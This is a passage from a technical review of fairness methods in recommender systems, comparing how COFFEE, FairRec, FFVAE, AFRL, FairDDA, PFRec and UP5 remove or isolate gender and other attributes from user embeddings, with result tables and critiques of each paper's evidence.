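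Because of the subtraction, every adjusted reward would be zero if all three "woman" texts mentioned exactly three features and all three "man" texts exactly six. The generator would then learn nothing from the pair, despite the gap in feature counts.

### Results on video games

The main experiment used 59,374 Amazon reviews of video games by 9,511 users. Amazon's data include names but not genders, so Wang and colleagues inferred gender with a name classifier and dropped users whose names it could not label confidently. COFFEE depends on attribute labels as much as removal does, and these inferred labels may be wrong for some users.

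In the table below, the group gap is the difference between the average number of features in men's and women's explanations. The two swap columns give the change in features after a token swap, one for each explanation and the other for a whole group's average. BERTScore and ROUGE-1 compare the generated text with the user's actual review. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and BERTScore uses a language model's vectors to credit words with similar meanings.

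| Generator | Group gap | Swap, individual | Swap, group average | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PETER | 1.18 | – | – | 14.14 | 19.95 |
| Removal with a discriminator | 0.62 | – | – | 12.84 | 16.13 |
| Token without the quality penalty | 1.40 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 14.08 | 17.73 |
| COFFEE | 0.68 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 14.12 | 16.73 |
| COFFEE-NT | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 14.02 | 17.38 |

COFFEE-NT adds the number of words in the text to the quality measure, because longer explanations mention more features.

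The token on its own made the inequality worse, raising the gap from 1.18 to 1.40. This is unsurprising, since the generator can use the token directly to imitate a group's reviewing habits. Wang and colleagues also trained with the token and then blocked the generator from attending to it when writing. The gap fell to 0.63, BERTScore to 12.72 and ROUGE-1 to 16.55, all close to the results for removal. This supports part of their argument, that a generator predicts the user's own words less well when it cannot use gender, whether the information is removed during training or blocked afterwards.

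Plain COFFEE left a larger group gap than removal (0.68 against 0.62), but it lost almost no BERTScore compared with the raw model, while removal lost 1.30 points. Its advantage was smaller on ROUGE-1, where it lost 3.22 points and removal lost 3.82, so it avoided only about a sixth of removal's loss. Of COFFEE's 3.22 points, 2.22 were lost before the quality penalty was switched on.

Neither score is ideal, because each rewards similarity to the user's own review. One woman in the data, Noemi, reviewed a Nintendo controller in five words. The raw generator wrote an equally short sentence for her, while COFFEE wrote three sentences. The extra words lower COFFEE's ROUGE-1 score, so part of the loss may come from the fuller explanations it was designed to write. But COFFEE's text for Noemi also praises "the feel of the box", which raises the feature count without telling her much about the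 controller.

Li, Zhang and Chen had already warned that word-overlap scores can fail to show when a generator writes the same sentence for everybody, so they also measured the share of unique sentences. Wang and colleagues do not report that share. They base their claim that COFFEE preserves personalisation only on how similar its output is to users' reviews.

COFFEE did better on other data. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 265,646 film and television reviews, on Yelp restaurant reviews, and with NRT, an older recurrent network, in place of PETER. In the Yelp tests, the attribute is a restaurant's price range, which describes the item rather than the user.

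| Test | Raw group gap | Removal | Token without the penalty | COFFEE | COFFEE-NT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV, PETER | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Yelp, PETER | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Games, NRT | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Films and TV, NRT | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Yelp, NRT | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Across six tests, including the games test with PETER, plain COFFEE had a smaller gap than removal in four, the same gap in one and a larger gap in one. COFFEE-NT had a smaller gap than removal in all six. Plain COFFEE also had a higher BERTScore than removal in every test and a higher ROUGE-1 in five, though usually by less than a point. The token without the penalty widened the raw gap in four tests, so the smaller gaps come mainly from the quality penalty. Wang and colleagues did not apply a quality penalty, such as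 one on the difference between the two groups' average feature counts, to a generator without an attribute token, so their results cannot show whether the token is needed.

### Stronger penalties and human ratings

To see how fairness affects quality, Wang and colleagues raised the weight λ on the quality penalty from 0 to 0.5 on the film and television data. They report that the individual swap change fell by about 77% and BERTScore by only about 3%. The numbers behind these percentages are in doubt because the graph's caption gives starting values of 12.42 for the swap change and 14.08 for BERTScore, but the results for films list 1.47 and 19.72, and 14.08 is the BERTScore for games. In the main film results, where λ was 0.2, the swap change fell by 23%, from 1.47 to 1.13.

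Wang and colleagues also recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each questionnaire named a film and showed two explanations, one for the real user and one for the same user with the other gender. The raters scored both from 1 to 5. They collected 150 valid questionnaires each for the raw generator and COFFEE. With COFFEE, the average difference between the paired scores fell from 0.85 to 0.57 for informativeness, from 0.82 to 0.64 for detail and from 0.89 to 0.58 for helpfulness. Average quality scores barely changed, except for detail, which fell from 2.52 to 2.38.

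These ratings are the best evidence that counting features captures something readers notice. It is unclear how raw PETER generated text for the other gender, because it has no token to swap. The differences also could not have reached zero, because two randomly sampled texts often get different scores even when gender plays no part.

The individual swap change in the games experiment has the same problem, because each average comes from three sampled texts. If the feature count varied between texts with a standard deviation of 2, two such averages would differ by about 1.3 even if the token had no effect. COFFEE's score was roughly the same, at 1.26. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the count varied. The change in a group's average is more informative, because random differences mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations.

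### What a swap shows if the vector still leaks

A counterfactual test that swaps the gender token leaves the embedding of the user's other information unchanged. If gender can still be predicted from that embedding, changing a man's token to "woman" only pairs a woman's label with a man's embedding, so the test measures only the effect of the label.

Suppose the number of features in an explanation is 5 plus a contribution from the token and a contribution from the remainder embedding. The token adds 0.1 for men and subtracts 0.1 for women. The remainder embedding still encodes gender, and it adds 0.5 for the average man and subtracts 0.5 for the average woman. Swapping tokens changes the count by only 0.2, which looks almost fair, yet men get 1.2 more features on average than women. A generator could even pass the swap test perfectly if its output depended on gender only through the remainder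 embedding. The quality penalty would not discourage this, and because the embedding is frozen, fine-tuning would not change how much gender information it leaks.

Only the discriminator guards against this, and Wang and colleagues set its weight λ_D to 0.5 for games and Yelp but to 0 for films and television, which switched it off. The human ratings therefore come from a version with no mechanism for removing gender from the remainder embedding. With NRT on the film data, swapping tokens changed a group's average by only 0.04 features, while men and women still differed by 0.24. Leakage could explain the remaining difference, but men and women in the data also reviewed different films, which could explain it too.

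Testing whether an attacker could predict gender from the vector next to the token would help to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. They report that, before they added the quality penalty, swapping the token changed the feature count by more than one for over 92% of users in the games data, and they conclude that they had effectively separated gender from preference. This result shows that the generator used the token, but not that gender was missing from the vector.

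Earlier work on rewriting text shows that swapping the separate attribute input can work well even when the attribute is still in the vector. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) examined a model that receives a review's sentiment separately and uses a discriminator to remove it from the vector that encodes the text. At the strongest setting, the discriminator was right 52% of the time, close to guessing, but a new classifier of the same design recovered the sentiment from the finished vectors 85% of the time. They then built a rewriter without a discriminator, which could still change attributes such as gender and sentiment on command because it learned to overwrite whatever the vector contained about them.

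COFFEE's strongest result is the drop in the group gap, because it does not depend on swapping the attribute token. The gap compares explanations written for real men and real women, and it falls regardless of which part of the representation carried the difference. A company can use it to check whether explanations are equally informative for both groups, but not whether its user vectors still reveal gender.

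### Tokens and swaps since COFFEE

Little later work uses a learned attribute token to rank items. *DifFaiRec* (2024), a diffusion-based recommender, comes fairly close. It gives each group a vector and uses attention to combine that vector with a user's own, simulating a user in the other group. It aims to keep recommendation quality the same for both. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* also uses a vector for each attribute, but computes it from the user embedding, so there is no shared token to swap.

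With large language models, the attribute is usually a phrase in the prompt, which researchers swap to audit a trained model. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recommend films, using MovieLens-1M data that omitted users' gender. They then requested ten films for each viewing history twice, describing the user once as male and once as female. The average overlap between the two lists, measured as the number of films on both divided by the number on either, was 0.81, or roughly nine shared films out of ten. Rewording the request without mentioning gender gave an overlap of 0.75, though in a version of the model that wrote film titles differently. Swapping "male" for "female" may therefore have changed the list no more than a paraphrase would.

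Other models' recommendations change far more. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, changed one sentence, such as "The user is a woman", in prompts to six open-weight models and scored the change in the ranked list from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common). On MovieLens, the average score was 0.45 for gender, 0.63 for age and 0.71 for race. These general models could name any film, whereas Goksu and colleagues trained theirs on viewing histories and restricted it to a fixed catalogue, which may explain some of the difference.

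Lu and colleagues also tested whether erasing gender inside a model makes its output more stable. They suppressed the direction in Qwen3-32B's hidden vectors that distinguished the two prompts. This shrank the internal difference almost eightfold, but the change in the recommended films grew from 0.36 to 0.76. Reducing gender information in the vectors can therefore make the recommendations more sensitive to a gender swap.

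Researchers disagree about whether a list that changes with the attribute is unfair. *FAIDER* (2026) treats it as a problem and selects items so that the list stays close in meaning when only the attribute changes. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) takes a position closer to COFFEE's, under which a system should equalise accuracy. In its example, a model recommends mostly different films to a woman once it knows her gender, and the paper considers this fair because the new list matches her known tastes as well as the old one did.

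The direction of the quality gap also depends on the generator. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (2023) found that every model tested wrote longer film explanations for women than for men. GPT-3.5 averaged 86 words for women and 81 for men, while GPT-4's averages differed by one word. Length is only a rough guide to quality, and these models are now old, but a correction designed for generators trained on Amazon reviews could target the wrong group when used with other generators. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the question to the reasons that language models give for high-stakes decisions.

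In a language model, the result of a swap also depends on how the prompt signals the attribute. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) swaps names typically associated with each group, while other studies state the gender outright. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that the difference between groups changes in size, and sometimes reverses, across several kinds of cue. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), highly explicit cues produce more bias than implicit ones, although real users seldom state their gender so explicitly. COFFEE avoids this problem because its generator has only one token for each gender.

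Another difficulty, also found in language models, is that the rest of the input can contradict the label. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their gender and then asked about hobbies, food or drinks stereotypically linked to another gender. They trained simple classifiers to read the user's gender from the hidden vectors of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. In Gemma 2 9B, the stereotypes also affected the answers, which mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. Pushing the hidden vectors towards the stated gender largely corrected the error. When users had not stated a gender, however, pushing the vectors towards "no information" generally failed to keep the stereotype out of the answers.

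## Splitting the embedding into attribute factors and a remainder

A recommender with an attribute token requires each user's gender. Some researchers instead train the recommender to infer gender from the user's history. It collects the gender information in one part of the user's embedding, the attribute factor, and makes recommendations from the rest, the remainder embedding. Training still requires users who have stated their gender, but new users can get recommendations without stating theirs.

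### Two vectors for each news reader

In *FairRec*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to news. They argue that removing gender from a single vector is difficult because gender helps predict which stories people click. The recommendation loss therefore keeps putting gender into the vector while the reversed gradient takes it out. FairRec uses attention networks to compute two vectors for each reader from the headlines the reader has clicked.

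- The attribute factor, g, goes to a classifier that predicts gender, and training rewards correct predictions.
- The remainder embedding, r, goes to a discriminator with gradient reversal.

An orthogonality penalty also pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. For each user it equals

|g·r| / (‖g‖ × ‖r‖),

which is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. The recommender minimises

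L_rec + 0.5 × L_class + 0.5 × L_orth − 0.5 × L_disc,

where L_class is the classifier's loss on g and L_orth is the average penalty.

During training, a story with vector q gets the score (g + r)·q. The attribute factor g can account for clicks that gender predicts, so storing gender in r does less to reduce the training loss. Once deployed, the system drops g and ranks stories by r·q.

The orthogonality penalty cannot hide gender by itself. Suppose every woman has g = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), and every man has g = (−1, 0) and r = (0, −1). Then g and r are at right angles for every user, so the penalty is zero, but the second number in r still reveals the user's gender. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that the penalty helped in practice, even without the discriminator.

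The researchers tested FairRec on a month of clicks by 10,000 readers, of whom 4,228 had given their gender. Their attacker predicted gender from the stories at the top of each reader's list, not from the vectors. The test used equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Recommender | Attacker's accuracy, top story | Attacker's accuracy, top ten stories | NDCG@10 |
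|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS, the model FairRec builds on | 63.1% | 70.1% | 0.413 |
| Removal from a single vector | 58.9% | 66.7% | not reported |
| The same with an adjusted gradient | 57.9% | 65.5% | not reported |
| FairRec | 51.1% | 53.4% | 0.402 |
| Random order | 50.1% | 50.0% | – |

FairRec's lists revealed almost nothing about gender, and NDCG@10 fell by 2.5%. Wu and colleagues give no accuracy for removing gender from a single vector, so the experiment does not show that splitting loses less accuracy. Removing gender from a single vector at a higher strength might have hidden it equally well with a similar loss.

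In the FairRec paper's example of the intended effect, a woman had clicked stories about a baseball player's illness, the Oscars and Miss Universe. NRMS scored a story about an American football coach 0.24 for her, and FairRec raised the score to 0.81. The paper's explanation is that NRMS ranked the story low because men read more football news, even though this woman might have liked it.

Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that interests unrelated to gender may end up in both vectors. The classifier trains g to contain gender information but does not penalise it for containing anything else. Dropping g can therefore also remove some of the reader's other interests.

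### One number for each attribute

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, had already proposed a stricter split that covers several attributes at once. Their model, FFVAE, is a variational autoencoder whose code consists of a remainder r and one number g_k for each protected attribute. Training maximises

Training maximizes (log-probability of the input) + α × (log-probability of the true attributes) − γ × (dependence between the parts) − (distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed standard one), where α and γ are the weights on the attribute and dependence terms.

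The model computes the probability of attribute k as σ(g_k), so each number serves directly as the prediction of its own attribute. The dependence term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of codes and the distribution that would result if r and all the g_k were independent:

KL( q(r, g₁, …, g_M) ‖ q(r) × q(g₁) × … × q(g_M) ).

To estimate this term, FFVAE trains a discriminator to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, rather than to predict gender. In a shuffled code, r comes from one person and each g_k from another. If r still contained gender, shuffling would often pair a woman's remainder with a man's gender number, and the discriminator could detect the mismatch. Training pushes the encoder towards codes for which the discriminator does no better than chance.

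A platform can hide gender by deleting the number that encodes it or replacing that number with random noise, and can hide both gender and age by deleting both numbers. One trained model therefore handles every combination of hidden attributes, as long as the parts of the embedding are independent.

Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE and other autoencoders on simple images of shapes, not on a recommender. They made shape correlate with horizontal position, then predicted position from each image's code with the number representing shape removed. FFVAE almost eliminated the difference in predictions between shapes with little loss of accuracy, while the other autoencoders reduced it by no more than about 0.05.

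FFVAE had more difficulty with real data. In one test, the task was to predict violent crime in 1,994 American neighbourhoods while hiding three attributes: the percentage of Black residents, their average income, and the percentage of residents who spoke English poorly. These attributes are correlated, and FFVAE did not beat the alternatives on every combination of them. In photographs of celebrities, it failed to find a solution with a small group difference for some subgroups, even though Creager and colleagues had chosen three attributes that are only weakly correlated. They remark that earlier research gives little guidance on separating correlated attributes.

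### Does disentangling make predictions fairer?

FFVAE learns a disentangled representation, in which each part should correspond to one underlying factor. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether such representations lead to fairer predictions when nobody has labelled the sensitive attribute.

They first prove that even an ideal predictor can violate demographic parity when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent. Suppose half of all women and half of all men like romances. Liking romances counts as 1, being a woman counts as 1, and the recorded data show only the sum. A sum of 0 means a man who dislikes romances, and 2 means a woman who likes them. A sum of 1 means either a woman who dislikes them or a man who likes them. A predictor that matches the true probabilities then answers "likes romances" for 75%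 of women and 25% of men. If the data had recorded taste and gender separately, the predictor could have ignored gender.

Locatello and colleagues then examined 12,600 representations of simple images and more than 90,000 predictors trained on them. With the least fair representations, changing the sensitive factor shifted the distribution of predictions by 15 to 25 percentage points on five of the seven datasets. Higher scores on five of six measures of disentanglement were consistently associated with less unfairness. Predictions from more disentangled representations were also more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the association between disentanglement and lower unfairness was weaker but remained in most datasets.

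These datasets contain every combination of factors equally often. Gender and film taste, however, are correlated, which is why embeddings leak gender. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, extended the work to correlated factors in a study of 4,260 models. In one dataset, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. A score for how much the learned representation mixed the two rose from 0.08 without the correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at 0.09. Unfairness also rose with the strength of the correlation.

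This happens because these autoencoders treat the numbers in a code as independent. A model with one number for size and another for angle would therefore generate combinations that rarely occur in the data, and a model that mixes size and angle fits the data better. With as few as 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues could correct the mixed numbers and reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17.

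### AFRL, step by step

*Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* presents the most developed version of the split for recommenders. Its method, AFRL, works on finished user embeddings from an existing recommender without changing the recommender itself. It is designed to keep complete information about every attribute a user permits and hide only those the user objects to.

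**The attribute factors.** AFRL has one encoder per attribute, a small neural network that turns the original embedding e into a factor g_k. The factor should contain everything e reveals about attribute k and nothing else. AFRL expresses this as an information bottleneck, which minimises

−I(g_k; a_k) + β × I(g_k; e),

where I is mutual information and a_k is the true attribute value. The first term rewards information about the attribute, and the second penalises information taken from the embedding in general. Neither quantity is easy to compute, so training minimises a substitute:

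½‖g_k‖² − β × log(probability that a classifier gives to the true value, using g_k).

Training alternates between the classifier and the encoder. Penalizing the factor's squared length is a substitute for penalizing the information taken from e, and it shrinks any part of the factor that the classifier does not use. However, it does not guarantee that a factor holds only its own attribute, because small numbers can carry as much information as large ones. For example, if an encoder multiplied the whole embedding by 0.001, the penalty would be tiny, but an attacker could multiply by 1,000 to recover everything.

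The two formulas also use β differently. A larger β compresses the factor more in the first formula, but gives more weight to predicting the attribute in the second. The reported tuning fits the first formula, because factors held less attribute information as β grew.

**The remainder.** Another encoder produces r from e by minimising

‖r − e‖² − λ × (sum of the discriminators' losses).

The first term keeps the remainder r close to the original embedding. The second makes it hard for three discriminators, one each for gender, age and occupation, to predict their attribute from r. The remainder should contain no information about any of the three, even those the user permits, because the factors for the permitted attributes supply that information.

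Each user's request is a mask, a row of zeros and ones with a zero for every attribute to hide. If Bea wants to hide her gender but permits age and occupation, her mask is (0, 1, 1). AFRL multiplies each factor by its entry in the mask, so all 64 numbers in her gender factor become zero.

A final network, the fusion network, combines r and the masked factors, 256 numbers in total, into a new 64-number user embedding. The original recommender uses this embedding as it used the old one. Training draws a random request for each user at every step and adjusts the fusion network with the Bayesian personalised ranking loss, so a single network learns to handle all the combinations.

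No discriminator checks the output of the fusion network. If r still contains traces of gender that help to rank films, training on the ranking loss will push the network to use them.

### The comparison on MovieLens-1M

The table gives AFRL's results with SASRec on MovieLens-1M. The filters come from Li, Chen and colleagues, and PFRec uses learned prompts to hide attributes. The test ranks each user's next film against 99 others. When users hide gender, age and occupation together, the AUC is the average over all three.

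| Method | NDCG@10, gender hidden | Attacker's AUC, gender hidden | NDCG@10, all three hidden | Attacker's average AUC, all three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, untreated | 0.5709 | 0.7554 | 0.5709 | 0.6883 |
| Filters | 0.4808 | 0.6366 | 0.4746 | 0.6229 |
| PFRec | 0.4784 | 0.5179 | 0.4187 | 0.5173 |
| FFVAE | 0.4190 | 0.5677 | 0.3614 | 0.5962 |
| AFRL | 0.5571 | 0.5543 | 0.5493 | 0.5463 |

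Hiding gender lowered NDCG@10 by 2.4% for AFRL, compared with 16% for the filters and PFRec and 27% for FFVAE. PFRec hid gender better, with an AUC of 0.518 against AFRL's 0.554, so a platform that cares most about hiding gender could prefer it. The attacker may also have missed some leakage. It reached only 0.76 on the untreated embeddings, whereas Hua and colleagues' classifier reached 0.92 on SASRec in their experiments.

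Permitted attributes explain little of AFRL's lead. When users hide all three attributes, the mask erases every factor and the fusion network receives only the remainder, but NDCG@10 is still 0.549. Restoring age and occupation adds only 0.008. The remainder probably performs so well because training keeps it close to an embedding that the recommender can already use.

In the ablation, which removes one component at a time, leaving out the attribute factors lowered accuracy, and leaving out the remainder lowered it more. At the same removal strength, the version without factors had almost the same AUC as full AFRL. The AFRL paper gives these results only as graphs and concludes that the factors improve accuracy without making the recommendations less fair.

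The figures for the competing methods need checking. On the second dataset, which contains advertising clicks from the shopping site Taobao, the filters have exactly the same AUC with SASRec as with BERT4Rec for all seven combinations of hidden attributes, and NDCG@10 is exactly 0.02 lower with BERT4Rec each time. Two separately trained recommenders would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The size of AFRL's lead is uncertain on MovieLens too until somebody repeats the comparison.

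### When a permitted attribute predicts a hidden one

AFRL's case against removal concerns overlap. If gender correlates with occupation, removing gender also removes part of the information about occupation, even when the user has permitted its use. AFRL is meant to keep the occupation factor whole, including the part that overlaps with gender, "without loss of fairness". But a complete occupation factor must also reveal whatever occupation reveals about gender. Take 200 invented users:

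| | Technical job | Other job |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 |
| Women | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the remainder contains no gender information and the occupation factor contains only occupation. Even after the mask erases the gender factor, an attacker can guess "man" for everyone with a technical job and "woman" for everyone else. These guesses are right for 60 men and 80 women, for a balanced accuracy and AUC of 0.70.

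To hide gender completely, the factor must have the same distribution among men and women. Any classifier that predicts occupation from it would then label men and women "technical" equally often. Using that label for 20 men and 20 women would misclassify at least 40 men with technical jobs, while using it for 60 of each would misclassify at least 40 women. Any number in between also produces at least 40 errors, so a factor that hides gender can identify occupation for at most 80% of these users.

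The proof in the AFRL paper is meant to establish a different claim, that with ideal encoders the fused embedding keeps everything the original embedding contained about a permitted attribute. One step uses the fact that the permitted and hidden factors are independent given the original embedding. This is true of any two factors computed from the same embedding, and it does not limit what an attacker can learn from the occupation factor alone.

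*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) shows that requiring factors to be independent makes them less accurate when the attributes are correlated. In its example, two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and are observed with some noise. A linear model that was given the true values of both during training stored each attribute in its own number and explained 91.9% of their variance. When the two numbers had to be independent, the best possible model explained only 69.8%. More labels would not help, because accurate estimates of correlated attributes must themselves be correlated.

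FFVAE penalizes dependence between its factors, so it loses accuracy when attributes are correlated. AFRL has no such penalty between its factors, so it can keep all the information about a permitted attribute, but that information can also reveal a hidden attribute.

Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, conditional independence. The two numbers may correlate overall, but among people who share the same value of one attribute, the number for that attribute must carry no information about the other number. With this rule, their model explained 90.9% of the variance and did equally well on new data without the correlation, where the ordinary model fell to 87.6%.

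For the 200 users, a similar rule would require the occupation factor to look the same for men and women who have the same kind of job. The factor would then reveal nothing about gender beyond what the job reveals. Some users may want this when they permit occupation and hide gender, but it falls well short of hiding gender, since the attacker's AUC stays at 0.70. On a job site where women have historically held fewer technical posts, recommending by occupation would also keep showing those posts mainly to men.

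AFRL's ablation produced nearly identical AUCs, which suggests that this leakage was small on MovieLens. However, the occupation factor there was probably far from complete, because a factor computed from an embedding cannot contain more information about occupation than the embedding does, and an attacker predicted occupation from the untreated SASRec embeddings with an AUC of only 0.61. The problem would be larger on a platform whose data reveal occupation clearly.

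### Biased and debiased vectors in a graph

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, also train a separate representation to hold the attribute, but use it mainly to find gender in the data and in the other vectors. Their method, FairDDA, works with LightGCN, a simplified graph convolutional network. It learns three sets of vectors:

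- ordinary vectors, trained only to recommend well;
- biased vectors, which for users are trained to predict gender;
- debiased vectors, which make the final recommendations.

FairDDA first looks for links between users and films that seem to reflect gender. For each link, it calculates how far the film's score exceeds the average for the user's other films, once with the ordinary vectors and once with the debiased ones. If a romance is 0.3 above Ana's average with the ordinary vectors but only 0.1 above it with the debiased ones, FairDDA keeps the link with probability e^(0.1 − 0.3) = 0.82. It always keeps the link if the margin is at least as large with the debiased vectors.

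FairDDA then multiplies each debiased vector by the matching biased vector, element by element, and a small network uses the products to decide which features to weaken. Xu and colleagues call this masking, although their formula never sets a feature to zero. It multiplies each feature by a factor between 1.37 and 2, so even the most weakened feature keeps at least two thirds of its weight relative to the others.

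The method reduces dependence on gender mainly through a penalty called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares users in pairs and is high when pairs with similar biased vectors also have similar vectors in the altered graph. Reducing this penalty makes the altered vectors less dependent on gender. It requires no discriminator, so it avoids the back-and-forth training that can make gradient reversal unstable. Other losses preserve information about users' choices and pull the debiased vectors towards the altered ones.

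Xu and colleagues measure unfairness by comparing how often each item appears in men's and women's top-ten lists. The list gap below is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two distributions, where zero means no difference.

| Method, all using LightGCN | MovieLens-1M NDCG@10 | MovieLens-1M list gap | Last.fm NDCG@10 | Last.fm list gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.2018 | 0.2919 | 0.1971 | 0.2860 |
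| Bose and Hamilton's removal | 0.1963 | 0.1532 | 0.1887 | 0.1382 |
| FairRec | 0.1950 | 0.1536 | 0.1892 | 0.1397 |
| FairDDA without the dependence penalty | 0.2156 | 0.2462 | 0.2073 | 0.2235 |
| FairDDA | 0.2138 | 0.1183 | 0.2001 | 0.1023 |

FairRec had a large advantage on news, but it and plain removal performed almost identically on films and music. FairDDA had a smaller list gap than either method and was more accurate than untreated LightGCN.

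FairDDA was even more accurate without the dependence penalty, so that gain in accuracy did not come from hiding gender. Presumably the additional training on altered graphs helps when data are sparse. The fairer comparison is between FairDDA with and without the penalty. The penalty lowered NDCG@10 by 0.8% and Recall@10 by 8% on MovieLens-1M, and by 3.5% and 7% on Last.fm.

Occupation, with 21 categories, was harder to hide. FairDDA's list gap was 0.213, the lowest of the methods tested, but nearly twice its gap for gender. The paper reports the same gap, 0.2919, for untreated LightGCN on both occupation and gender. This is probably an error, so it is unclear how much treatment reduced the occupation gap.

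Xu and colleagues plot the debiased vectors in two dimensions and show that men and women overlap more than under a competing method, but they do not report how well an attacker can infer gender from the vectors. The plot discards most of the 64 dimensions, and a classifier trained on the full vectors could still detect gender in the discarded ones.

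## Removing an attribute only on request

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Selective Fairness in Recommendation via Prompts* that users should be able to choose which attributes a recommender ignores at any given time. Their example is that many listeners enjoy hearing what other people their age are playing, so a recommender that can infer age serves them better, but some of them will occasionally want something else. The platform trains one recommender on all its users' activity, and users who don't ask it to ignore any attributes keep the full benefit of personalisation.

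A platform's privacy requirements can also change over time and differ across regions, according to *LEGO*. Deleting training data does not meet these requirements, because a recommender retrained from scratch would infer gender again. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) therefore studies a strict setting in which removal can begin only after the recommender is trained.

Leaving the trained recommender intact makes removal reversible, because switching removal off restores the original recommendations. However, the original embeddings still exist and still leak the attribute. The switch controls whether a user's recommendations depend on the attribute, but it protects against theft only if the platform shares the treated vectors and keeps the originals secure.

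### The number of combinations

With n attributes, users can make 2ⁿ − 1 requests, which is seven for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. A platform can train a separate removal step for each request, or train one for each attribute and combine them. Li, Chen and colleagues compared the two options using filters, although they trained the recommender together with the filters instead of leaving it unchanged.

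Separate filters usually hid attributes better than averaged ones. Across four recommenders, two datasets and three attributes in each, the attacker's AUC was lower with separate filters in 17 of 24 comparisons. For age on MovieLens-1M, with probabilistic matrix factorisation, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.56 with separate filters and to 0.60 with averaged ones. But in a deeper neural recommender, the AUC for gender was 0.61 with the separate filter and 0.50 with averaged ones.

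Neither option was clearly more accurate. A matrix factorisation model had an NDCG@5 of 0.496 before any attributes were hidden. Hiding gender alone reduced this to 0.478 with separate filters and 0.465 with filters trained for averaging. Hiding both gender and age gave 0.471 and 0.473, respectively. Combining filters can therefore reduce accuracy, but this is a far smaller drawback than having to train and store 1,023 of them.

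### Removal tokens in PFRec

PFRec, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts from an ordinary SASRec model and freezes it. For each combination of attributes, it learns ten removal tokens and places their vectors in front of the user's history. Suppose Bea, who chose a romance and a comedy, asks the system to ignore her gender. SASRec then receives this sequence:

ten removal tokens for "gender", tokens for Bea's own attribute values, romance, comedy.

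The user embedding is SASRec's output at the last position. It depends on the whole sequence, so the removal tokens can change it without changing SASRec's weights.

PFRec also inserts small adapters after the self-attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. An adapter takes the layer's output X and computes

LayerNorm(X × W_down) × W_up + X,

where LayerNorm rescales each vector and the two W matrices are specific to the request. Because the formula adds X back, the adapter only has to learn a correction. The tokens and adapters train on the recommendation loss and against a discriminator for the chosen attributes, with λ = 1.

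A removal token represents a user's request, unlike the attribute token in COFFEE, which represents a fact about the user. Users who make the same request share the same removal tokens, whatever their gender. Omitting these tokens therefore shows what a user would have received without the request, not what a user of another gender would receive.

PFRec uses both kinds, since its input also includes vectors for the user's real attribute values. A vector indicating that Bea is a woman may help the model identify which part of her history to discount. The drawback is that the platform needs data on her gender to remove its influence.

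Wu and colleagues tested PFRec on two datasets of clicks from online shops. As a comparison, they attached Li and colleagues' separate filters to the output of SASRec. These are the results for hiding gender:

| Method | Attacker's accuracy, CIKM | NDCG@10, CIKM | Attacker's accuracy, AliEC | NDCG@10, AliEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, untreated | 90.0% | 0.544 | 84.4% | 0.541 |
| Filters | 79.8% | 0.383 | 83.5% | 0.479 |
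| PFRec | 78.4% | 0.475 | 73.2% | 0.495 |

PFRec beat the filters on both measures, but it still lowered NDCG@10 by 13% on one dataset and 9% on the other. It is unclear how much leakage remained, because Wu and colleagues don't report what share of users are in the larger gender group. An attacker with 78% accuracy may be doing no better than always guessing that group.

Updating all of SASRec for a request gave similar accuracy and leakage, so PFRec's advantage is that each request needs much less storage. PFRec doesn't reduce the number of attribute combinations to train for, because each combination has its own tokens and adapters.

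### Mixing prompts in UP5

Hua and colleagues make that objection to PFRec and propose UP5 to address it. UP5 works with P5, the language-model recommender, and leaves P5's weights unchanged. For each attribute, it learns a prompt made up of vectors placed before the ordinary text and another set of vectors for the part of P5 that writes the answer. A discriminator tries to predict the attribute from the average of the token vectors in the user's label.

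For a request covering several attributes, a module called the Prompt Mixture joins the single-attribute prompts end to end and uses attention to produce a new prompt. Each new token is

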